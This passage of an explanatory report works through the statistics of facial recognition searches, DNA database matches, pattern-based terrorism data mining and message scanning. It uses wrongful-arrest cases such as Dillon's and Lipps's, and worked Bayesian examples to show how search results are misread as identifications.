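Average precision can also hide differences between groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the 10 people falsely flagged in 2025 were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on the share of passers-by who were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time, but if a fifth were, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times. Calculating the precision for black people would also require the number of correct alerts for them.

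The mistake did limited harm in all 10 cases. According to the Met, officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a later statement about a court ruling in its favour, the force reported 12 false alerts for "last year", again with no arrests. An officer on the spot can get evidence that does not come from the face by asking for a name or looking at a document.

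### The dispute over DNA databases

Long before police had live face recognition, statisticians argued over the value of a match found by comparing DNA from a crime scene with a database of profiles. The random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person would share the crime-scene profile, corresponds to the false match rate. It is usually tiny when the sample is complete, but with degraded or partial samples it can be large enough for the size of the database to matter.

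The US National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) recommended that after a database search, experts should multiply the random match probability by the number of people in the database. With 300,000 people on file, a probability of one in a million would be given to the court as three in ten.

Ten heads in a row are good evidence that a coin is biased if someone chose that coin in advance, but poor evidence if they tossed 1,000 coins ten times each and picked one that came up all heads. A set of 1,000 fair coins would produce at least one such run more often than not. Similarly, a search of 300,000 profiles has 300,000 chances to produce a coincidental match. The product, 0.3, is the average number of false matches the search would produce if the real source were not on file.

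The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly disagreed in *Evaluating DNA profile evidence when the suspect is identified through a database search* (1996). They argued that a court needs to know whether this particular man left the DNA, which is a different question from how often such searches turn up somebody. The search also found that nobody else on file matches, which removes those people from suspicion. The match is therefore slightly stronger evidence against him than it would be if police had tested him alone.

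### One match, three ways of finding a suspect

Suppose that a million people could have left the DNA, that before any testing each is equally likely to have left it, and that the random match probability is one in a million. Leaving aside close relatives and laboratory mistakes for now, the value of a match depends on how police came to test the man.

In one version, police search a database that holds 300,000 of the million people, and he is the only match. The search rules out the other 299,999. Among the 700,000 untested people, an average of 0.7 would match by coincidence. The odds that he is the source are therefore 1 to 0.7, or about 59%.

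If police had instead picked one person at random from the million and found that he matched, 999,999 people would remain untested, and on average one of them would match too. The odds would be even. The database match gives slightly better odds because the search has eliminated more of the alternatives.

Now suppose that police already thought it 50% likely, based on witnesses and other evidence, that the man was the source, and that they tested only him. The odds before the test are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is a million, so the odds afterwards are a million to 1, which is a probability of over 99.999%.

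For the two cases without other evidence, a single formula gives the probability. With M possible sources, N of them tested, one match and a random match probability of p:

probability that the matching person is the source = 1 ÷ (1 + (M − N) × p)

Applying it to databases of different sizes shows how far Balding and Donnelly's answer departs from the Council's:

| People tested, out of a million | Council's figure (N × p) | Probability that the sole match is the source |
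|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 50% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 59% |
| 900,000 | 0.9 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

As the database grows, the case against the man becomes stronger, but the Council's figure makes the match look weaker. The rule does worst in the last row, which is a closed-set search like the one on the cruise ship. Everyone who could have left the DNA is on file and only one person matches, so he must be the source, yet the rule gives a figure of 1, which looks like no evidence at all.

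Multiplying by the size of the database is a poor way to assess the case against one man, but the Council's figure is still useful for deciding whether to run thousands of searches with partial profiles. Whoever makes that decision needs to know how often a search will implicate somebody when the source is not on file. If the average is 0.3 false matches per search, police will accuse a lot of innocent people unless they investigate each match further.

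### Why both likelihood ratios can be right

Anders Stockmarr defended a version of the Council's position in *Likelihood ratios for evaluating DNA evidence when the suspect is found through a database search* (1999). He objected that nobody could have stated the hypothesis "this man is the source" before the search, because the search supplied his name. Statisticians distrust hypotheses chosen to fit the data. Stockmarr instead compared the hypothesis that the source is in the database with the hypothesis that the source is not, since investigators could have stated both in advance.

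If the source is on file, a single match is almost what one would expect. If not, the probability of exactly one match is roughly N × p, or 0.3, ignoring a factor common to both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, while Balding and Donnelly's ratio for the same match is about 1.43 million. The two approaches seem to disagree by a factor of more than 400,000.

The statistician Philip Dawid replied in a 2001 comment on Stockmarr's paper that the two pairs of hypotheses become equivalent once the search is over. If the man is the only match, "the source is in the database" and "this man is the source" are true in exactly the same circumstances. The hypotheses had very different odds before the search, however, and Bayes' rule requires those odds as well as the likelihood ratio:

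| Hypothesis | Odds before the search | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The man is the source | 1 to 999,999 | 1.43 million | 1.43 to 1 |
| The source is in the database | 3 to 7 | 3.3 | 1.43 to 1 |

Both rows end at 59%. The first starts with a very improbable hypothesis and adds very strong evidence, while the second starts with a fairly probable one and adds weak evidence.

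A hypothesis chosen after the event does no damage if its starting odds are right. Suppose someone draws the seven of clubs from a shuffled pack. The draw is 52 times as likely if all the cards are sevens of clubs as it is with an ordinary pack, so the likelihood ratio in favour of that trick pack is 52. But there are 52 possible trick packs of this kind, and before the draw each had only 1/52 of the total probability of a trick pack. The two factors cancel, so the draw does not change the probability that the pack is a trick one.

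In *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy and the two-stain problem* (2003), Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps argued more generally that a likelihood ratio by itself causes difficulties in such cases, because it changes with the wording of the hypotheses. They argued that looking at the final odds avoids these difficulties. In a 2004 paper they proposed that experts who report a likelihood ratio should also show how its effect depends on the prior odds.

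That settles most of the mathematics, but not what an expert should tell a jury. Jurors who hear "one in a million" may take it as the chance that the defendant is innocent, which is 41% in the database example. If they hear "0.3" instead, they may dismiss evidence that has made a one-in-a-million possibility probable. Either number can mislead people who don't know how police found the defendant and what else connects him with the crime. Courts often have a reason to withhold how police found him, since revealing that he was on file may also reveal a criminal record.

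### Prior evidence against the person found

The man found in the database and the man whom police already suspected matched the same DNA profile, with nearly the same likelihood ratio. The probability of being the source is 59% for the man found in the database and over 99.999% for the suspect. The probabilities differ because there was evidence against the suspect before the test, while a database search can produce a name without any. Without such evidence, the likelihood ratio has to be weighed against the full number of people who might have done it.

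The lack of prior evidence also makes a search result more sensitive to mistakes about the error rate. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a false match at one in a million, but contamination or an unnoticed relative makes it one in 100,000. For the man already under suspicion, the probability falls only to 99.999%. For the sole match in the database, it falls from 59% to 12.5%, making him probably innocent, because seven of the 700,000 untested people would now be expected to match as well.

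Assuming that everyone starts out equally suspect can also understate the probability that the match is the source. People are often in the database because of an earlier arrest or conviction. If each of them started out three times as likely to be the source as each person outside it, the probability for the sole match would rise from 59% to 81%. Whether a court should reason from past arrests this way is a separate question, particularly where police have arrested some groups more than others.

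Evidence found after the search counts as much as evidence found before it, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order. If police establish that the man's phone was at the scene, and this is 100 times as likely if he is the source as if he isn't, the odds that he is the source rise from 1.43 to 1 to about 143 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. If they instead find an alibi of equal strength, the probability drops to 1.4%. So a search can be a sound way to begin an investigation if investigators then look for evidence both for and against his being the source.

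The later evidence has to be independent of the match, which is harder to achieve with faces than with DNA. An alibi or a phone record doesn't depend on a man's genetic profile. But a face search selects people who look like the person in the photo, so a witness who agrees that the man found looks like the culprit may only be noticing the resemblance that got him selected.

Ruling out everyone else on file also strengthens a face match less than a DNA match. The DNA calculation treats each person who doesn't match as eliminated, which is reasonable with a good profile. Face recognition sometimes misses the right person, especially with poor images, so someone with a low score could still be the culprit.

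## When a search result is treated as a confirmed identity

When police search a database with a picture from a crime scene, an investigator picks a name from the candidate list, usually one near the top. The name is only a lead at that point, but in at least 16 known US cases police then arrested the wrong person.

### From a photographed screen to a warrant

Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, is suing over an arrest of this kind. His lawyers' filings describe the whole sequence in unusual detail, though they are allegations rather than findings.

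Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. The next day an officer viewed the security footage and photographed the screen with his phone. In those photos the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures from the footage to nearby agencies.

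Torpey (2026) reports in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* that a patrol officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and emailed back what he called a match, which the software had labeled "Similarity: 93%". O'Connell's notes recorded "a 93% match on facial features". A similarity score is not the probability that the match is correct. The ACLU also alleges that nobody told O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

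O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, O'Connell replied that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. In January another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been busy during the incident but knew the culprit as a regular customer. Police never showed the girl any photos.

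The warrant application presented the face match and the manager's choice as two findings that agreed. It didn't mention the phone call or that the supposed regular lived 300 miles away. It also left out a search of licence plate cameras, which had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. A judge signed the warrant, and in August 2024 a deputy arrested Dillon at home. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

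Torpey reports another omission, alleged in a proposed new version of the complaint. Three days after the 93% result, an analyst at the same sheriff's office put the photo through several face recognition programs "with negative results", and nobody told O'Connell. A judge who knew about those searches would have had reason to doubt the 93% result, though they didn't clear Dillon, because the galleries searched may not have included him and any program would struggle with such a poor picture. The city opposes adding the new allegations, and its police department has said that the State Attorney's Office decides whether warrant requests go forward.

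### Checking a lookalike by eye

The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, so the manager's choice of him was not independent confirmation. It looked independent because she knew nothing about the software.

The way police assemble a line-up makes this worse. They place the suspect among "fillers", people known to be innocent who look roughly like the suspect. The ACLU points out that after a face search, the suspect resembles the culprit, while the fillers only resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory. Torpey reports that in Dillon's case, the girl had described a man in his sixties, but the five fillers were roughly 44 to 54.

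A line-up identification can be much weaker evidence when police found the suspect through a face search, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up of six 60% of the time. When the culprit is absent and nobody stands out, suppose she picks somebody 48% of the time, so each of the six has an 8% chance of being picked. If police found the suspect through a tip unrelated to his looks, she is 7.5 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If they found him through a face search and he is innocent, his resemblance to the culprit might raise his chance of being picked to 40%. She is then only 1.5 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty.

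| How police found the suspect | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, starting from 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tip unrelated to appearance | 60% | 8% | 7.5 | 65% |
| Face search | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |

The witness is equally sincere in both rows and may be equally confident. An investigator who treats the second line-up like the first will think the suspect is probably guilty when he is probably innocent.

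Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance keeps its full value. Suppose the county's plate cameras would have recorded the culprit's own vehicle 70% of the time. Finding no trace of the suspect's vehicle would then be 0.3 times as likely if he is guilty as if he was at home 300 miles away, and the 27% probability of guilt would fall to about 10%. This wouldn't prove his innocence, since the culprit might have come in somebody else's car, but it would test the match in a way that looking at the face again can't. Alibis, phone locations, payment records and fingerprints can also provide this kind of test. The ACLU suggests that the man in the McDonald's had ordered by phone or online, because the footage shows him collecting food he didn't order at the counter. The account used for the order might have identified him, and the complaint alleges that police never asked for it.

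### People choosing from a list

Before any witness is involved, someone has to choose from the candidate list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants compared a passport applicant's photo with the most similar faces that fraud-screening software had found in a large passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better. Highly trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, but were still wrong roughly three times in ten.

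These were posed passport photos, far better in quality than a picture of a screen. The software was much weaker than today's, but better software doesn't necessarily make the human task easier. When the right person isn't in the gallery, a stronger algorithm with more faces to search may find more convincing lookalikes.

Telling the reviewer what the software concluded can also bias the review. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked more than 300 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw a label saying that a person or a computer had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but didn't make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A second officer who hears "93% match" before looking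 at the photos may therefore accept a resemblance he would otherwise have rejected. Hiding the score and the first officer's choice would remove that pressure, but he could still mistake the lookalike for the person in the search photo.

Detroit's former police chief James Craig estimated that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, quotes the remark. Craig's figure did not come from a test, but it plausibly describes a candidate list. If a list has 25 names and one is the culprit, the other 24, or 96%, are wrong.

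### The wrong photo in Fargo

In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a bank fraud warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody and says she had never been to Fargo.

The error began with the photos used in the search. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud and searched with photos from fake identity cards that suspects had used. Fargo's police chief explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives received the result and wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with security camera images. He added that the person who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person in its photo. Even a flawless search could only have identified the woman in the photo, but the detectives needed to know who had carried the card into the bank.

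The two departments treated the same lead differently. West Fargo told MPR News that its detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case, while Fargo obtained a warrant. A&E cites a fundraising page, verified by Lipps's lawyer, which says her bank transactions place her in Tennessee at the time. Lipps also says that a five-minute conversation with a detective led to her release. Fargo's interim chief told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete". *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Lipps sued in September 2026, alleging that police had treated the search result as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it.

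The Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), addresses both mistakes. Officers should submit all the images from an incident, and may no longer use searches run by other police departments. They must state in their reports how many leads the search produced and how they checked the person's identity by other means, such as phone data or bank records. A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor.

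A policy's specific requirements matter more than its general statement that a match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach already had such a rule when its police pursued Dillon, but the ACLU says the rule didn't specify what officers had to do before seeking a warrant. An officer could sincerely believe that a line-up satisfied it.

### One search, three counties

Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a search result can gain authority as people pass it on. Between December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to an email list of police and private investigators. According to Yu and Wessler in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photo of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

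The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The other two counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. Both the identification and the first county's suspicion came from one search by an unknown person, but a detective in either of the other counties could reasonably have thought that a person had identified her and that another force had evidence against her. Detectives compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike.

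Williams had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail, and Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU and have taken up her case, say that social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. They also list people whom police arrested even though they looked visibly different from the culprit. One of them, Trevis Williams in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Height and weight are easy to check and a face search doesn't use them, so they can be better evidence than another comparison of faces.

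### The Kentucky ruling

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition to identify a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects US officials from suits for damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had argued that Osorio showed no such violation.

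The court has not yet found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A ruling by one federal trial judge doesn't bind other courts. Meredith also considered what Kilmer told the court that issued the warrant, and saw "good reason" to think that he would not have obtained it had he fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

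The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a line-up in which a witness chose her photo. A federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. A match alone did not meet that standard in Kentucky, but a match plus a line-up was enough to defeat Woodruff's claim in Detroit.

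Line-ups are the more common problem. The ACLU says that in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it counted, a witness picked the lookalike from a photo line-up. A ban on arrests based solely on a match would not have prevented those arrests. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit now bars its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law. Both rules treat the match and the line-up as a single piece of evidence, which they largely are.

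### Counting wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler named 14 people in April 2026. By July the ACLU counted 15, after it emerged that Jacksonville's sheriff had jailed Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man, for nearly three months over a car theft. Osorio is on neither list, so the total is at least 16.

The count can't be turned into an error rate, because the true number of wrongful arrests is unknown and probably higher. Christopher Gatlin's case became public in January 2025, more than three years after St. Louis police arrested him in August 2021. Williams's case took nearly five years to become public. Someone whose warrant doesn't mention face recognition may never learn that a search was involved. The list also leaves out disputed cases such as that of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He maintains that the match was false, but he could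 not get enough information about the system to challenge the match in court.

Calculating an error rate also requires the number of arrests that followed a face search, and the United States has no national count. Sixteen mistakes would be a scandal if there were a thousand such arrests, but would compare well with many other kinds of evidence if there were a million. The total number of searches couldn't be used instead, because most searches don't end in an arrest. Most of the known victims are black, but for the same reason, their share of the list can't show how much greater the risk is for black people whom police search for.

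The cases are better evidence of how the errors happen. They come from different states and involve different software, and in case after case the police had, or could easily have gotten, a fact that contradicted the match.

### Britain's national database

British police search the Police National Database with a threshold, so a search can return nothing. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's search algorithm in a study that the Home Office published in December 2025. At one of the lower thresholds, the laboratory found these false positive identification rates (FPIR):

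| Person searched for | FPIR |
|---|---:|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At that setting, a search for someone who was not on file was about 100 times as likely to produce a false lead if the person was Asian as if the person was white. The figure for black people as a whole hides an even larger gap, because nearly all the false positives involved women.

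A higher threshold greatly reduced the differences, and police chiefs ordered its use. They soon reversed the decision after forces complained of getting fewer leads, the Guardian reported in December 2025. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

That drop overstates the loss to investigators, because some of the missing results would have been false. But if the laboratory's rates hold in real use, false positives alone can't explain the 42-percentage-point fall, since even for black women they occurred in only one search in ten. Many of the discarded results were probably correct. The police therefore had a real reason to prefer the lower threshold, but its false positives fell mostly on black and Asian people.

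### What searches contribute to investigations

Police defend face search as a way to get a name when they have only a picture. New York's police department said that in 2019 it received 9,850 requests for face searches and found 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes. The figures don't show how many matches led to a conviction or how many of the cases detectives would have solved anyway. The department also said it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a match, but it said this before its officers arrested Trevis Williams in 2025.

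The best attempt to measure face recognition's effect on crime is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024), which uses data on 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Homicide and other serious violence fell in cities where police had adopted the technology, relative to other cities, with no accompanying increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. The study supports the police case, but cities that buy face recognition may also buy other technology or change their policing at the same time, and the study can't fully separate these effects.

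In an Ohio murder case, a face match pointed police to a man named Tolbert. They got a warrant for his home and found a gun that they say was the murder weapon, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Tests on a gun don't depend on what its owner looks like, so they could support the face match or show that it was wrong. But a trial judge excluded the gun from evidence because police had not told the judge who issued the warrant about the face search, and prosecutors appealed.

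Such a search still intrudes on an innocent person if the match is wrong. Some follow-up steps, such as checking where a suspect lives or requesting plate records, are much less harmful. Investigators who take these steps first can discard many false leads before the person named hears of them. In Dillon's case, O'Connell requested the plate records but applied for the warrant even though they didn't support the match.

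### Mobile Fortify

A detective with a candidate list usually has weeks to look for other evidence, but agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use face search on people in front of them and may decide within minutes whether to detain them.

Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by ICE agents, sends a photo to the Traveler Verification Service, the border agency's system for checking passengers. If the system finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database, according to a privacy document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. People can't refuse, and the government keeps the images for 15 years even when nothing matches. By February 2026, ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times, WIRED reported.

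An internal email described the app as providing "real-time biometric identity verification", according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. Another email told officers to use it on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", which is identification rather than verification.

Moving from the airport to the street removes the short passenger list that made the original system reliable. The databases behind Mobile Fortify contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and a person stopped in the street may not be among them. London's live cameras produce about one false match in five billion comparisons. At that rate, software that made 1.2 billion separate comparisons would return a false match in about 21% of searches for people who weren't on file. This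 figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of the app's performance, because many of the images are probably of the same people, the app may search only some of them, and a stricter threshold would lower the figure.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has told reporters that the app is lawful, uses a deliberately high matching threshold and queries only limited immigration datasets. If the datasets are that limited, a typical search covers a gallery much smaller than 1.2 billion. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the department said on another occasion that it would not "confirm or deny" its methods. It has not released field error rates that would let outsiders test its account.

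A case from Oregon suggests that the threshold does not always protect people. An agent testified that he photographed a handcuffed woman and the app returned an identity he called "a maybe". The agents had a rough independent test, which was to call out the name, and her lack of response counted against the match. They then ran the same kind of search on a second photo, and the app returned a different identity, so at least one of the two was wrong.

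According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, ICE officials told the committee that a match in the app is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and that officers may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. Thompson is a critic of the app, but if his account is accurate, this policy goes further than anything in the police cases. O'Connell allegedly left the contrary evidence out of his application, whereas ICE's officers would have permission to ignore it. A birth certificate has no photo and could belong to someone else, so it can't settle the matter alone. But because it doesn't depend on the person's face, it is one of the few things an American citizen could produce on the street to show that the app had found the wrong person.

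## Surveillance without a named suspect

A detective with a crime-scene photo doesn't know the culprit's name, but he knows a crime took place and is looking for the person in the photo. A search for a pattern can start without a crime or a photo. Analysts describe behaviour that might come before an attack, such as certain journeys, purchases and phone calls, and software returns everyone whose records fit.

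Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, call this pattern-based analysis. They contrast it with subject-based analysis, which starts from a known person or thing and follows the links to others. In August 2001, for example, the FBI began looking for two al-Qaeda suspects, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Both had California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. He had also booked his plane ticket with the same address and bank card as another future hijacker. Jonas and Harper argue that following such links might have disrupted the September 11 plot without any new technology, though they admit this is easier to see in hindsight.

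### A test that is right 99% of the time

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning terrorist attacks. An agency runs a test on everyone's records that flags 99% of the plotters and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Plotters | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 990 | 2,999,990 | 3,000,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 296,999,010 | 296,999,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 299,999,000 | 300,000,000 |

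The test finds nearly all the plotters but also raises about three million false alarms, so only about one flagged person in 3,000 is a plotter (a precision of 0.03%). By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 99, but those odds start at 1 to 299,999. If a first check on each flagged person took one working day, the checks would occupy more than 13,000 investigators for a year.

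The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 3.3 per million for half of the flagged people to be plotters. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras achieve roughly that rate on London streets. But they compare faces with a watchlist of photos of particular people, and an officer can often settle a doubtful alert by asking for a name. A search for unknown plotters has no equivalent photos to compare against, and an innocent person has no document to show that she isn't planning a plot.

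### Why card fraud is easier to find

Banks search everyone's payments for patterns of fraud, and this works well enough that they keep doing it. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that a bank's software is right 99% of the time. Out of a million payments, it flags 990 fraudulent ones and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. Such unreliable flags would be a terrible basis for arrests, but the bank can message the cardholder to ask whether she made the payment. She knows the answer, and her reply gives the bank another labelled example for improving the software.

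Jonas and Harper point out that fraud models learn from many thousands of known cases a year. Terrorism produces one or two major incidents every few years, each with its own plan and methods, so software has no stable pattern to learn. A mistaken terrorism investigation also does far more harm, both to the agency and to the person under suspicion, than a misdirected marketing letter. Direct marketers tolerate false positives of over 90% because a letter to someone who won't buy wastes perhaps a dollar and a moment of the recipient's time.

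An agency without examples could flag anything unusual instead. Jonas and Harper object that terrorists could defeat such a search by behaving as normally as possible, and that innocent people are often unusual in some way.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) took a similar view of data mining, finding it useful against consumer fraud but less helpful against terrorism because so little is known about which patterns indicate a plot. The committee expected even well-managed programmes to produce significant rates of false positives, especially if they were highly automated. As The Noisy Channel (2008) reported, it concluded that automatically identifying terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It also found no scientific consensus that techniques for behavioural surveillance were ready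 for use against terrorism.

### Ranking leads without accusing anyone

Defenders of pattern search can reply that a flag need not be an accusation. Software can rank people by score, and investigators can then quickly and unobtrusively check the highest-ranked names and drop most of them. In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) answered Jonas and Harper directly, arguing that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that features such as tamper-proof audit logs could keep those tools under familiar kinds of oversight.

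The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If the agency gives everyone it has flagged a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, the false alarms fall from three million to 30,000, and 980 of the plotters are still flagged. A third such test leaves about 300 false alarms and 970 plotters, so 76% of the people still flagged are plotters.

But independent tests are hard to find. Two tests that both use phone records will tend to flag the same innocent people, just as a witness tends to pick the lookalike that a face search has already selected. Each new test also requires more information about the people still on the list. Three million innocent people would have to undergo closer examination before the numbers became manageable, and Jonas and Harper warn that each round would be more invasive than the last.

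Jonas and Harper also describe a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, made after the attacks of September 2001. Asher searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He found 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider this a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong, even though the attack had already happened.

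As a ranking of leads, though, the list looks impressive. One name in 240 was a hijacker's, compared with about one person in 16 million in the population, and an agency could have checked all 1,200 people on it. The better objection is that Asher chose his criteria after the attack, so we can't tell from his list how many hijackers he would have found the day before, or how well he would do against different people with a different plan.

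### Three ways to scan private messages

Technology companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and for adults who approach children to abuse them. Their three methods range from checking messages against a list to judging whole conversations. All three can run on the same messages, so they allow a fairer comparison of narrow and open-ended searches than terrorism and card fraud do.

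Matching software looks for copies of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. It reduces each file to a string of numbers, called a hash or fingerprint, which changes little if someone resizes the picture. It then compares that fingerprint with those of the confirmed images. PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool of this kind, according to the European Commission. Matching is identification rather than verification, because the software checks each file against a whole list, which works like a watchlist.

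The Commission's 2022 impact assessment put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. A service that carries 10 billion files a day would see at most one false match about every five days if that is the rate per file. If it is the rate per comparison, checking each file against a list of a million fingerprints raises the limit to one in 50,000 files, or 200,000 false matches a day.

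Scientists who oppose scanning argue that even matching inevitably makes mistakes, and that nobody has evaluated these tools openly and objectively. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* replied that people had made the same predictions about PhotoDNA years earlier, and that the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized". That record is evidence against the higher of the two rates, but it doesn't replace a published test.

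Matching can't find an image that nobody has reported before. To find new images, companies use classifiers, models that learn from confirmed examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. According to the same impact assessment, a classifier from Thorn, a US non-profit, could reach 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the abuse images in a test set.

Precision depends on how common abuse images are, so it doesn't carry over from a test set to a messaging service. Suppose half the test images showed abuse. The two figures then imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 0.08% of innocent images. On a service where one image in a million is new abuse material, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 images for each one it correctly found, and its precision would fall from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The real proportions are unknown, and a company could set a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

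A mistaken flag can do lasting damage. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged a father in San Francisco over photos he had taken of his toddler for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is the most open-ended task of the three, because the software has to judge what a conversation means rather than examine an image. The impact assessment cited an accuracy of 88% for a Microsoft tool, but the meaning of that figure depends on how accuracy was measured. If the tool judges 88% of all conversations correctly, it could wrongly flag roughly one ordinary conversation in eight. If instead reviewers uphold 88% of its flags, that share depends on which conversations the tool examined.

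In a September 2025 letter, more than 500 scientists wrote that no algorithm can detect unknown abuse images "without committing a large number of errors". Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, quotes the letter in *'Danger to Democracy'*. He also reports that experts who later examined a revised proposal told EU governments in a letter that current AI was "far from being precise enough" to identify grooming in text.

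Figures from actual use might settle some of this, but according to Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, the Commission's 2025 evaluation found too little data to judge whether scanning was proportionate and could not link scanning to convictions. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office says it received about 206,000 reports from the US clearing house for such material in 2024 and judged almost half of them not to be criminal under German law. That share combines all three methods, and some of those reports may have identified the image correctly even though it was not criminal in Germany.

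### The EU negotiations

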